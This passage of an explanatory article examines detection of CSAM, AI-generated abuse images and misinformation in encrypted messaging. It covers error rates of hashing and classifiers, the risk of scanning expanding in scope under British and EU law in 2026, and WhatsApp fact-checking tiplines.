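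Matching can still help with later copies, such as when the same fake resurfaces at the victim's next school. It also suits debunked stories that keep coming back, which made up more than a third of the viral misinformation in Garimella and colleagues' Indian sample. A phone with a list of debunked images could warn recipients about some of these without notifying anyone else. It would miss others, because the same claim can arrive with a different picture, and AI makes new pictures easy to make.

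Classifiers work better on new images. A nudity classifier can flag an image whether or not it is a real photograph, so Communication Safety could blur a faked nude that arrives on a 14-year-old's iPhone through iMessage. However, it can't identify the image as fake. It may also miss humiliating pictures without nudity, such as the images of women in bikinis that Grok produced in large numbers.

A detector of AI-made images on every phone would not distinguish harmful images from harmless ones. Most of the AI images that Chauchard and Garimella found in Uttar Pradesh were harmless, and only about 1 percent contained hate speech. Even a perfect AI detector would therefore raise around a hundred warnings for every hateful picture it found, and it would not flag hateful pictures that people had made without AI. Existing detectors also miss many images from the most photorealistic generators.

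False news is the hardest case for a phone to detect, because the falsehood is often in the caption and an image classifier can't identify it from the pixels.

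## How often would detection on the device be wrong?

Harmful pictures are so rare that a detector can be right about 99.9 percent of innocent pictures and still be wrong nearly every time it flags one. Matching against a list of known images avoids this problem if its error rate is even roughly as low as its makers claim. A classifier that searches everyone's messages for new abuse material, including newly generated images, probably does have this problem.

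### Why rarity matters so much

Suppose people send N images, of which a share p is harmful. A detector with recall r flags Npr of the harmful images. If its false positive rate is f, it also flags N(1 − p)f of the innocent ones. Dividing the harmful flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If users of a messaging service send a billion images a day and one in a million is harmful, a detector with a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful images each day. It also flags about a million innocent ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.09 percent, or roughly one correct flag in 1,100.

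Better recall would barely raise precision, which would still be only 0.1 percent if the detector caught all 1,000 harmful images. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of more than a thousand, to about nine in ten million.

The assumption of one in a million seems reasonable. EU rules let companies scan unencrypted messages for CSAM, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the results. Microsoft identified about 26,000 items as CSAM among the 9.6 billion it processed worldwide in 2024, or 2.7 per million. LinkedIn found one item among roughly 24 million images and videos from the EU. These figures leave out whatever the companies' tools missed, and nobody knows the share in encrypted chats.

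A large company could afford to have people check a million false flags a day. At ten seconds a picture, it would need about 350 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The greater harm would be to the senders, since strangers would look at a million of their innocent private pictures every day. Many would be pictures of children or of naked adults, because these are the easiest to mistake for abuse material.

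Precision also depends on what the detector is looking for. If one picture in a thousand on a teenager's phone contained nudity, a nudity classifier with the same recall and false positive rate would be right about 47 percent of the pictures it flagged. That might be tolerable for a warning that the teenager can dismiss.

### The rates claimed for matching

PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, is the most widely used tool for finding known CSAM. The Commission puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Apple tested NeuralHash, the perceptual hash in its abandoned 2021 design, by comparing 100 million innocent photos with hashes from NCMEC's collection, and found three false matches. To be cautious, it then assumed a worst-case rate of one in a million.

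The table applies these rates to the imaginary service. It keeps recall at 90 percent and assumes every harmful image is already listed, which favors matching.

| False positive rate | False flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent, as in the first example | About 1,000,000 | 0.09 percent |
| 1 in a million, Apple's worst case | 1,000 | 47 percent |
| 3 in 100 million, Apple's test result | 30 | 97 percent |
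| 1 in 50 billion, claimed for PhotoDNA | One every 50 days | Over 99.99 percent |

The PhotoDNA figure is poorly supported. It comes from 2019 testimony by Hany Farid, who helped create the tool. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, point out that Farid did not explain how he arrived at it. They also quote a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, which already included a limit of one error in 50 billion, so the figure may have started as a target.

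Counting false matches in a test could hardly have confirmed a rate as low as 1 in 50 billion. If a test of n innocent images produces no false matches, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Confirming a rate of 1 in 50 billion this way would take about 150 billion innocent images with no false matches.

Results from real use are more convincing. In 2024 Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching had flagged in the EU, which implies a precision of about 99.5 percent. In 2023 they rejected 18 of 1,576. Some of these mistakes may have come from innocent images on the list rather than from accidental matches, and a better hash wouldn't prevent mistakes caused by the list.

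Such figures, which the Commission presents as error rates, are shares of flagged items, so they can't be used as f in the formula. Meta's figure is even harder to interpret because it includes only mistakes that users successfully appealed. Meta restored about 1,800 of the 1.5 million items it had acted on in 2024, or 0.12 percent. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel mistakenly describe this 0.12 percent as a false positive rate in line with their own estimates, which it doesn't support.

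### One wrongly flagged account in a trillion

Apple estimated that any given account had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of being wrongly flagged, based on a threshold of about 30 matches. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains how Apple chose that threshold. Apple took its worst-case rate of one false match per million photos, assumed a photo library larger than any real customer's, and calculated how many matches to require to make a mistake sufficiently unlikely.

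A threshold on the number of matches can make false alarms much rarer. At one false match per million photos, a library of five million would produce five on average. If the matches occur independently, the chance of at least 10 is about 3 percent, of at least 20 about one in 3 million, and of at least 30 about one in 35 trillion.

But photos in the same library are not independent. A parent may take a dozen nearly identical pictures of a baby in the bath, and if one accidentally matches a listed image, the others may too. Suppose that false matches always came in bursts of ten, with the same average rate. Three bursts would then be enough to reach the threshold, and the chance of that would be about one in 70 for the five-million-photo library. For a more ordinary library of 50,000 photos, it would be about one in 48 million, or around 20 wrongly flagged accounts in every billion. The burst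 size is invented, but the calculation shows how much the one-in-a-trillion figure depends on assuming independence.

There is some evidence that errors cluster by type of picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on 202,599 pictures without people and the same number of celebrity portraits. They found 12 accidental matches among the portraits and none among the other pictures. If NeuralHash spread pictures evenly over all its possible values, the first accidental match should have taken about 280 trillion pictures, but with the portraits it took about 70,000. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results.

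Twelve matches among some 20 billion pairs of portraits is about one in 1.7 billion. At that rate, a phone that compared a new portrait with a list of a million similar ones would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of a false match, roughly 600 times Apple's worst case. This doesn't predict the rate for a real system, because abuse material doesn't consist of posed celebrity portraits, and Apple got a far lower rate with the real list. The researchers also project that over 5 percent of portraits would match another in a collection of 100 million, but that involves comparing every picture with every other, whereas a phone would compare its owner's pictures with a list.

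Apple's test and the portrait study can both be right if errors are concentrated in a few kinds of picture. The average rate would then understate the risk for anyone who takes many such pictures, though not for most people. In a critique of Apple's parameters, Open Privacy similarly points out that outsiders don't know what was in the 100 million test photos, and that NeuralHash may not treat all images alike. Apple separately tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults and found no false matches, but a test of that size can't rule out a rate of six in a million, six times the assumed worst case.

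Apple's second hash and human reviewer would probably have kept an innocent parent from being reported to the police, but a stranger could still have seen the parent's pictures of their child in the bath.

### Can anyone measure the error rate for new material?

*Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, a September 2026 article in Internet Policy Review by Vera Wilde of the Charité hospital in Berlin, separates two choices that lawmakers tend to conflate: whom to scan, and whether to look for known or new material. Scanning everyone produces more false flags because harmful images are rarer among the images checked, but better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers can reduce that problem. Wilde thinks engineering will not help with the second choice.

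Analysts have confirmed each listed image of known material, so a tester can check whether the software recognises those images and leaves others alone. New material is by definition unreviewed, so a tester has no confirmed examples to check the software against. Wilde draws on work that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on ideas of Alan Turing. A sample of known species can indicate roughly how often the next animal will belong to an unknown species, but not what that species looks like. Even that estimate assumes that the population stays the same, but offenders change their behaviour. Wilde concludes that nobody can establish beforehand, even in principle, how accurately a detector will identify new material.

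A developer could probably measure the false positive rate without knowing what future abuse material will look like. Nearly all the pictures that people send are innocent, so the developer could run a classifier on a large random sample of them and count the flags. With a million pictures, the developer could measure a rate of 0.1 percent to within about 6 percent of its value.

A test on donated pictures would probably underestimate how often a classifier is wrong. Many people would donate landscapes, but few would donate a nude they sent to a partner or a photo of their child's rash they sent to a doctor, and a classifier is most likely to make mistakes on pictures like these.

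Wilde's argument is much stronger for recall. Developers can hold back some confirmed abuse images during training and then see how many the classifier flags. They can also train it on material confirmed up to the end of one year and test it on material from the next, which shows how quickly its performance declines. But somebody has already found and reviewed every held-out image, so the test leaves out any kind of material that nobody has noticed.

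Checking flagged items after a launch can reveal a classifier's precision. Yubo, a social network popular with teenagers, uses AI to find new CSAM and grooming (adults' attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes). According to the Commission, its moderators took no action on 20 percent of flagged cases in 2023 and 13 percent in 2024. This suggests a precision of about 80 and 87 percent, compared with 0.09 percent in the first example. Perhaps grooming is more common on Yubo than CSAM is among ordinary pictures, or perhaps Yubo flags only the clearest cases and misses many others. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that most of a classifier's flags need not be false alarms.

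Audits are much worse at finding misses. In the first example, the detector misses 100 harmful images among nearly a billion that it doesn't flag, so auditors would have to look through about ten million private pictures to find one miss. On an encrypted service, even checking the flagged pictures means someone outside the chat sees them. All of this evidence comes only after the system has flagged people.

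Developers' own figures also need careful reading. The Commission cites Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, as saying that its classifier can reach 99 percent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". By the formula, both numbers can be true only if at least 9 percent of the tested images were abuse material. On the imaginary service, where one image in a million is abuse material, the same false positive rate gives a precision of at most 0.1 percent.

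Detection of known material is easier to test in principle, but independent researchers can't access the database behind PhotoDNA and have to use substitutes, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel did. Wilde notes that the matching industry's widely quoted figure of one false positive in a trillion has no published methodology. Apple made a similar-sounding claim, but it was about accounts, and Apple published its main assumptions.

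Wilde wants the law to treat the two kinds of detection separately and to require a credible validation plan before anyone deploys a detector for new material. The European Commission's proposal applies the same standard, that a technology be "sufficiently reliable", to known material, new material and grooming. Wilde's demand is sensible, even though developers can probably measure more before deployment than Wilde thinks.

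### What this means for fresh AI-made images

Only a classifier can find newly generated images, since no list contains them yet. According to the Commission, NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before. A classifier's recall is measured on older images, and a new generator may produce images that look quite different. Nobody can say how many of these the classifier is missing until reviewers have confirmed a good number of them.

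Generated images can also be hard for reviewers to label. Investigators can sometimes establish the age of a person in a photograph, but a person invented by a model has no age, so reviewers have to judge by appearance. They may disagree about a picture of someone who could be 16 or 20, and when they do, it isn't clear whether the classifier has made a mistake.

Errors are less of a problem when a phone only warns its user about nudity, because the classifier doesn't have to judge anyone's age and nudity is common enough for many of the warnings to be right. Searching everybody's messages for new AI-made CSAM and reporting the results is far harder to justify, because the material is very rare, the classifier's recall is unknown, and mistakes have severe consequences.

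### Right about the picture, wrong about the person

Prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, have seen both kinds of error. Their cybercrime unit has studied classifiers on material police had seized from suspects, and Wilde reports false positive rates of 5 to 7 percent. The classifiers flagged babies in nappies and even flowers.

On the imaginary service, a false positive rate of 5 percent would mean 50 million false flags a day, far too many for scanning a population. It would be unfair to judge the classifiers by that figure, because they are research systems and the researchers accepted more false alarms in order to miss less evidence. They can still be useful for sorting evidence. Suppose a seized hard drive holds 100,000 pictures, a tenth of them abuse material, and a classifier has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. It flags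 9,500 harmful pictures and 4,500 innocent ones, so about two flags in three are right, and the police are spared the other 86,000 pictures.

The same unit declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 after concluding that the people referred to it had done nothing wrong. Intruders had hijacked their social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. The software identified the pictures correctly, and the mistake was inferring that the accounts' owners had posted them. A detector with no false positives would therefore have produced the same referrals.

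Moving detection onto the phone wouldn't fix this. If an intruder used a stolen account on a different phone, the check on that phone would find the pictures and the report would still name the account's owner. Apple's threshold of 30 pictures wouldn't help much either, since an intruder can post 30 as easily as one. A prosecutor had to read each of the 2,300 referrals before dropping it. The unit has only 13 prosecutors, who completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025.

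Human review catches such mistakes only if someone checks the material. Meister (2026) reports in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* that Germany's federal police, the BKA, accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos. One was a documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. The police had evidently not checked the videos and admitted the error only after a journalist asked about it.

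### The case for matching, and the official figures

Supporters of scanning can fairly reply that matching has been used for over 15 years and that reviewers confirm nearly everything it flags. They can also point out that not scanning means missing every known abuse image. Each time somebody shares one, the child in it is harmed again. NCMEC's reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC partly attributes the overall drop in its reports to services adopting end-to-end encryption and ending their detection efforts.

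The European Commission says voluntary reporting has helped protect many children. It says authorities identified thousands of victims and companies removed millions of images and videos. The removals are well documented, but the link between reporting and identified children is less clear. Germany counted 19,344 children in 2024, far more than most other countries, but its total includes cases that had nothing to do with the internet. Austria, which counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, had six. The Commission says it can't use the data to clearly link reports to convictions or to determine definitively whether the rules are proportionate.

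Germany also records how many reports describe a crime. According to the interior ministry, the federal police and the government's commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025), the BKA received 205,728 tips from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law. The year before, 89,336 tips were relevant, also about half (Bundestag, 2025). Some of the other tips were surely false alarms, but critics sometimes count them all as such, even though companies report under American law and a picture can be reportable there without being a crime in Germany.

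The voluntary rules lapsed for a time in 2026, which might have shown how much they contribute. The BKA still received over 10,000 tips a month, and Meister (2026) concludes in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the lapse had not changed this. However, the monthly average in 2024 was about 17,000, so tips may have declined, whatever the cause. EU countries have since restored the rules until 2028, still without covering end-to-end encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Talks on a permanent law ended without a deal in September, the campaigner Breyer (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*.

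The evidence for matching also comes from servers, where the company can see the pictures. Google achieved 99.5 percent precision there using hash lists and reviewers. Matching on the phone could use the same hashes, but a company that kept innocent pictures private would have fewer chances to notice and correct its mistakes.

### What detectors miss

There are far fewer published figures for misses than for false alarms. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found at least 4,629 pictures in their portrait collection that duplicated or closely resembled another. NeuralHash missed about 65 percent of them. PhotoDNA missed 24 percent at a strict setting and 18 percent at a looser one, although earlier research had suggested it would miss less than 1 percent. The looser setting also raised the number of accidental matches from 1 to 32.

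These rates probably overstate how often ordinary copies would be missed. The collection's near-duplicates include separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose, which a tool for recognising copies of a listed picture doesn't necessarily need to match. Still, the gap between 1 percent and 18 percent is wide enough that somebody with legal access to the real material ought to repeat the test and publish the result.

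Requiring several matches before flagging an account increases the number of misses. If a hash matched only half of the listed pictures in somebody's library, that person would need about 60 of them before Apple's system was likely to flag the account. Apple accepted this to protect innocent customers, and any system that waits for several matches involves a similar trade-off.

New material lowers recall further. If half of all harmful images are new, a matching system that catches 90 percent of the known ones catches 45 percent overall. As AI makes new images easier to produce, the share caught could fall while the system's reported precision stays high. A classifier can find some of the images that matching misses, but raising its threshold to flag fewer innocent people makes it miss more. Measured recall may also overstate how often the system catches determined offenders, since Abelson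 and colleagues warn that knowledgeable adversaries can evade both matching and classifiers.

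## Does scanning stay limited to its first purpose?

Scanning technology can be used for more than one purpose, so any limits have to come from law and politics. Since June 2026, the British government has moved from asking for nudity filters on phones to promising a law. Some politicians also want a different filter on every adult's phone, but no British law requires either filter yet. In the European Union, lawmakers have mostly narrowed a very broad 2022 proposal, although a leaked draft from late November would reopen part of it.

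### The argument in three premises

Abelson and colleagues predict that a scanner introduced to find child abuse images would come under "enormous pressure to expand its scope". Their argument rests on three premises:

1. The company that runs the scanner can change what it looks for remotely.
2. The phone's owner can't inspect what it looks for.
3. Governments can compel the company to make a change.

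Few people dispute that scanners can be changed remotely, since lists and classifiers reach phones through ordinary software updates. Abelson and colleagues write that only a policy decision would limit such a scanner to abuse images. An update would be enough to make it search text, voice or video, and that update may not need the company's consent. French and Dutch police took over Encrochat, a chat app that drug dealers used, by getting its update server to send out a doctored version of the app.

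Secrecy about what a scanner looks for is partly unavoidable. People can't tell from a hash what picture it came from, and nobody could lawfully publish the CSAM itself for the public to check. Apple's 2021 design would have protected individuals from being singled out by letting people confirm that everyone had the same list, but it wouldn't have shown them what was on it. A classifier has no list. It consists of millions of numbers, and even its developers can't tell from them everything it will flag.

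How far a government can compel a company varies by country. Outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, Abelson and colleagues expect weaker legal restraints and a longer list of targets, typically including LGBTQ+ content and political activists. Democracies make demands too. In 2025 Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud data, from British users after the government reportedly sought access to data encrypted this way (Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues, *Children Are Not the Enemy*, 2026). Apple could respond by withdrawing one feature, but if the law required a scanner on every phone, Apple could avoid a demand concerning that scanner only by leaving the British market.

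If all three premises are true, extending a scanner would take little work and be hard to notice, but it doesn't follow that anybody will do it. Apple and Google could also put a new scanner into any update, so a determined government could already demand one. But ordering a company to build a scanner for political cartoons would take engineers, time and probably a public fight, whereas adding cartoons to an existing list would take only a few new entries. The argument is strongest as a claim about how much easier the first scanner makes the next demand.

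### More content, more people, heavier consequences

A scanner can grow in three ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

Scanning can expand beyond the content it was first meant to find. Abelson and colleagues note that EU governments named terrorism and organised crime alongside child abuse in a 2020 resolution on encryption. They also imagine courts ordering that phones block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners then seeking the same treatment for pirated films. Rules for material on companies' servers have already expanded in this way. France and Germany had long required companies to remove Nazi material, and the EU then extended the duty to terrorist material in all member states.

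Some of these extensions would be welcome. The girls in Almendralejo had good reason to want phones to block the faked pictures of them. A wider scope that a parliament has openly debated is quite different from one that users can't detect, although "function creep" sounds like an accusation in either case.

Scanning for more kinds of content also often makes a scanner less accurate. To find grooming or terrorist recruitment, software has to read text, which is harder than recognising a picture already on a list. Europol, the EU's police agency, has used a list of about 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. Abelson and colleagues expect that scanning everybody's phone for such words would flag many law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers.

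A scanner can also cover more people, such as adults as well as children, or everyone instead of just suspects. This may only require changing a default setting.

Finally, the consequences of a match can become more severe, as when a warning becomes a block or a block becomes a report. This can make a previously tolerable error rate intolerable. An audit of the list wouldn't reveal the change in consequences, because the list would be the same.

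### Which premise each reply meets

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) addresses the problem that users can't inspect the scanner. It presents three cryptographic protocols for systems that compare pictures with a hidden list. The first lets a phone confirm that particular outside groups have approved the list. The second lets the company prove that a given lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing what is. The third ensures that users eventually learn about false matches.

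A newspaper could therefore demand proof that its photograph of a protest isn't on the list. But it would first have to suspect that the photograph was listed, and the proof wouldn't cover a different picture of the same protest. The proof also wouldn't restrict what the phone does after a match, or help if the phone used a classifier instead of a list. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer accept that technology alone can't settle whether the public should trust such a system.

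Another reply is to list a picture only if several independent bodies have submitted it, as Apple planned to do. This partly addresses the premise about compulsion. It also fits the security engineering principle of relying on more than one party wherever possible, which Abelson and colleagues endorse. But allied governments could each pressure their own national body, and a government could also order the company to drop the rule.

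Requiring an image to appear in more bodies' collections also makes the list shorter. If each body held a random 60 percent of known abuse images, two would share 36 percent of them and three only 22 percent. Real collections probably overlap more, but each additional body would still leave some known images off the list.

Legal limits address the premise about compulsion most directly. A law can restrict scanning to certain content, exclude encrypted messages, require a judge's approval or expire on a fixed date. Such limits can cover people and consequences as well as content, which no proof about a list can do. But the parliament that enacted them can repeal them, and a company or agency might break them without anyone outside noticing.

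Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, who were senior technical officials in British intelligence and cyber security, dispute the conclusion more than the premises. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), they argue that people should judge each kind of abuse and each design separately. They find no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of the situations society will face.

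Scanning designs differ a lot, and who learns the result matters even for function creep, the spread of scanning beyond its first purpose. When a phone blurs nude pictures, anyone can send it a cartoon or a photograph of a protest and see whether it blurs that too. People would probably notice a broad extension to political content within days. Nobody could have run this test on Apple's 2021 system, which hid every match from the phone's owner. Still, even if a design is safe today, a government could require changes to it in five years.

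### Britain: requests, promises and one law

British politicians and regulators took several steps on scanning in 2026, with very different legal force:

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | The government gives Apple and Google three months to block nude images on children's devices | A request, backed by the threat of a law |
| September | Accuracy standards for scanning tools take effect under the Online Safety Act | Law, but Ofcom has not announced an accredited tool |
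| 8 September | The government promises to legislate for nudity blocking on devices | A plan with no date |
| November | Lord Nash and Jess Phillips call for CSAM filters on every user's phone | A campaign proposal |
| 16 November | The regulator Ofcom finalises rules for online platforms, without scanning on devices | Rules that need Parliament's approval |

The June request already covered cameras, search and third-party apps as well as messages, and it would require adults to verify their age before taking, viewing or sharing nude pictures, according to TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026). Signal objected that surveillance and censorship capabilities "never remain narrowly scoped", however sincere the promises.

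Three months later Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told Parliament that the companies had made significant commitments but that they did not "meet the scale of this crisis". She promised a law "as soon as we can" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*). *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) sets out the principles that filters must be on by default and work across the whole device, and that only adults who have proved their age may take, view or send nude images. The government would reconsider the need for a law if the companies did all this voluntarily.

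The scope therefore barely changed from June to September. Phones were still meant to block nudity, but the degree of compulsion changed. Adults had been included from the start, because a phone that blocks nudity until its owner proves their age has to scan the pictures of adults who haven't done so. The published principles concern blocking, with no mention of reports to the police.

The September announcement did leave room for scanning to expand in another way, because the government is exploring a law that could also require apps used by children to prevent access to nudity. If this applied to an encrypted chat app, the check would have to run on the phone, since the app's servers couldn't decrypt the pictures.

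Nash, a Conservative peer, and Phillips, a Labour MP who was safeguarding minister until May, propose broader scanning. *Großbritannien* (Bergmann, 2026), citing The Observer, reports that their cross-party group wants phones and tablets to detect and hide CSAM for users of all ages. The filters would cover AI-generated material, stop people from creating or livestreaming abuse, and reach existing phones through a compulsory update. The group has not specified how accurate the filters must be or what should happen after a false alarm.

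Nash and his allies may simply have used the September announcement about children's phones to revive an old demand when they proposed in November to scan everyone's. The sequence looks like function creep, but Nash had already put similar amendments to the House of Lords, which rejected them. Phillips had also criticised the government for hesitating over device-level protection when she resigned, before the June request. Their proposal shows that influential people want a wider scanner, but not that the government's plan made them want it. If ministers don't adopt the proposal, Nash intends to offer it as an amendment to a planned national security law.

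The next day, Ofcom responded to campaigners who wanted scanning on phones by saying that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices", referring to the Online Safety Act (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Here a legal limit worked as intended, because the regulator did not claim a power that Parliament hadn't given it. But this limit protects phones only from Ofcom's rules under the present Act, and the law that Nandy promised would impose duties on device makers directly.

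Section 121 of the Act also lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, including in private messages. The software must first meet the government's accuracy standards. Ofcom did not rule out using this power to introduce client-side scanning. Ofcom has not yet used Section 121, but it is significant because it is already law.

Ofcom's November rules will require large platforms to look for previously unseen CSAM as well as known material, but only in content that users share publicly. However, Ofcom dropped a June 2025 plan to require automatic fraud detection because it considers only the tools for finding CSAM images reliable enough. It plans to consult next year on what to do about other harms. Scanning stayed narrower here because the detectors weren't good enough, so this limit will weaken as they improve.

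### The European Union: a wide proposal that shrank

The EU's scanning plans mostly started broad rather than expanding later. The European Commission's May 2022 proposal covered known child sexual abuse material, new material and grooming, so it already included new images and text. It also covered end-to-end encrypted messages through client-side scanning, as Rudl (2026) recounts in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

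The European Parliament narrowed the plan in 2023. According to Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*, Parliament kept compulsory detection only for users already known for such offences, and only where a court ordered it. It also rejected scanning of encrypted messages.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, took two years longer. In 2025 Denmark, then chairing the Council, tried to revive compulsory detection even for encrypted services. According to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, the attempt failed because several countries opposed it and because of concerns about data protection and mass surveillance. Denmark then suggested removing Articles 7 to 11, which contained the detection obligations, and making voluntary scanning permanent (Council of the EU, 2025).

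In their position of November 2025, the governments dropped compulsory detection but left open its return by requiring the Commission to assess within three years whether detection obligations are necessary and feasible. The Netherlands welcomed the change, but pointed out in a statement to the Council of the EU that making voluntary scanning permanent would end the periodic reassessment of the rules.

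Expiry dates have given the Parliament influence over scanning rules. The temporary rules that let companies scan unencrypted messages were due to lapse on 3 April 2026, and the Council wanted to extend them unchanged. Talks collapsed in March after the Parliament's negotiators insisted on changing the scope, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*. The rules lapsed, leaving companies without a clear legal basis for voluntary scanning until the Council approved a replacement on 23 July, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. The replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, runs until 3 April 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

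The permanent law is still being negotiated. By June 2026 the Commission, Council and Parliament had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of it too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), an overview of the talks. Their main dispute now concerns messages without end-to-end encryption. The Parliament wants searches to target individual users, require a judge's approval and cover only known material. The Council presidency insists that the rules must not hinder or delay voluntary scanning for known material, new material and grooming, according to the summary of its note on the September talks in Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026).

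The governments disagree about which content to scan for. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November shows that at least nine countries support voluntary scanning for all three categories. Several others would leave out grooming, and some want to scan only for known material. France's representative presented the exclusion of encrypted content as a concession to the Parliament.

That concession may not last. Ireland, which now chairs the Council, has proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted communication from the rules on voluntary scanning. The French outlet Contexte published the leaked text on 1 December. The German Bar Association warns that this change could permit client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The change would allow companies to scan on the phone but not oblige them to, and Signal at least would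 almost certainly refuse. If governments pressed other companies to volunteer, those companies could no longer answer that EU law doesn't cover such scanning.

The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss their negotiating mandate. The campaigner Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had just urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The next round of three-way talks is due on 8 December, and Reuter describes a deal there as far from certain. Without a deal, the interim regulation, which excludes encrypted messages, will continue to apply until April 2028.

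### How well the prediction has held up

Neither Britain nor the EU has required client-side scanning of encrypted messages, so we can't tell from either case whether such a system would grow after its introduction. This makes Signal's claim that such capabilities never stay narrow hard to test here. Politicians in both have repeatedly sought scanning that would reach more people or more private places, and several of those attempts failed. The EU's governments did give up compulsory scanning, but before anyone had built it.

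Apple's Communication Safety is closer to a real test because it has run on phones for years. Within about five years, it has grown in all three ways: it expanded from nudity to gore and violence, became automatic for everyone under 18, as Bergmann notes, and added a parental passcode for young children. In the other direction, Apple dropped its plan to notify parents. Many parents would call these changes improvements, but the changes still support the premise that a company can easily extend a scanner once it is on the phone.

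The EU's permission for voluntary scanning has also lasted longer than first planned. It began in 2021 as a temporary measure and now runs to 2028. The Council wants to make it permanent, so legislators would no longer have to renew it. The permission has not given companies access to encrypted messages.

The most alarming prediction is that governments would use scanners on political speech, but neither record contains an example. That is somewhat reassuring about democracies with active courts and parliaments, although an extension through a secret list might never become public. It doesn't show that people in other countries would be safe, because their governments could demand access to a scanner that Apple or Google had built for Britain.

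Legal limits on scanning do hold, but only while enough legislators are willing to defend them. In the EU, opponents of scanning needed more than three years to get encrypted messages excluded from the permanent law, and the agreement was only provisional. The Irish draft could undo much of that agreement by deleting one explicit protection.

How easily ministers could extend phone filters beyond nudity depends largely on how the promised British law defines what phones must block. If the law itself limits blocking to nudity, ministers will need Parliament to pass a new law before they can add anything else. If it lets ministers add categories by regulation, they could do so with much less scrutiny.

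## What do tiplines bring to light?

Tiplines reveal much of the deceptive material that spreads widely through encrypted chats, sometimes before it reaches large public groups. They work only if a recipient is suspicious enough to ask about a message, so they miss most of what people send to a single victim or exchange willingly.

### From a forwarded message to an answer

A tipline is usually a WhatsApp account that a fact-checking organisation runs and advertises. Somebody who doubts a message forwards it to the account, as they might to a friend. Like an ordinary user report, forwarding doesn't weaken the encryption.

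Software compares the tip with earlier tips and published fact-checks. If it finds a match, the user gets an answer at once. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) includes a demonstration in which a user asks about alkaline foods and COVID-19 and immediately receives an existing fact-check. If nothing matches, the tip goes to human fact-checkers, who look for evidence in credible sources such as government portals, academics and doctors. The tipline sends their finding to the user's chat, and anyone who forwards the same claim later can get it without waiting.

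The matching software has to recognise a claim in many versions. For images, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, used PDQ, a perceptual hash from Facebook. They treated two images as the same if fewer than 31 of the hash's 256 digits differed. (Their article gives the length as 64 digits, apparently by mistake, since more than a third of unrelated images would then match.)

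For text, a language model turns each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they are in different languages. Earlier tests of this method on similar data gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, of 0.73. The average for English and Hindi was 0.85.

### The tipline of the 2019 Indian election

Kazemi and colleagues studied Checkpoint, a tipline that the Indian organisation PROTO ran during the 2019 general election with technical help from WhatsApp. Between March and June it received 157,995 messages, of which 82,676 were unique: 37,823 texts, 34,655 images and 10,198 links.

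The researchers compared these tips with posts from over 5,000 WhatsApp groups that discussed politics and had publicly available invite links. In the same four months, the groups carried about 669,000 texts and 1.3 million images. The researchers also compared the tips with 1.2 million images from ShareChat, an Indian social network, and 5,444 published fact-checks.

| | Images | Texts |
|---|---|---|
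| Share of items posted over 100 times in the public groups that also reached the tipline | 67 percent | 23 percent |
| Share of posts in the public groups that came after the first tip about the item | 38.9 percent | 32 percent |

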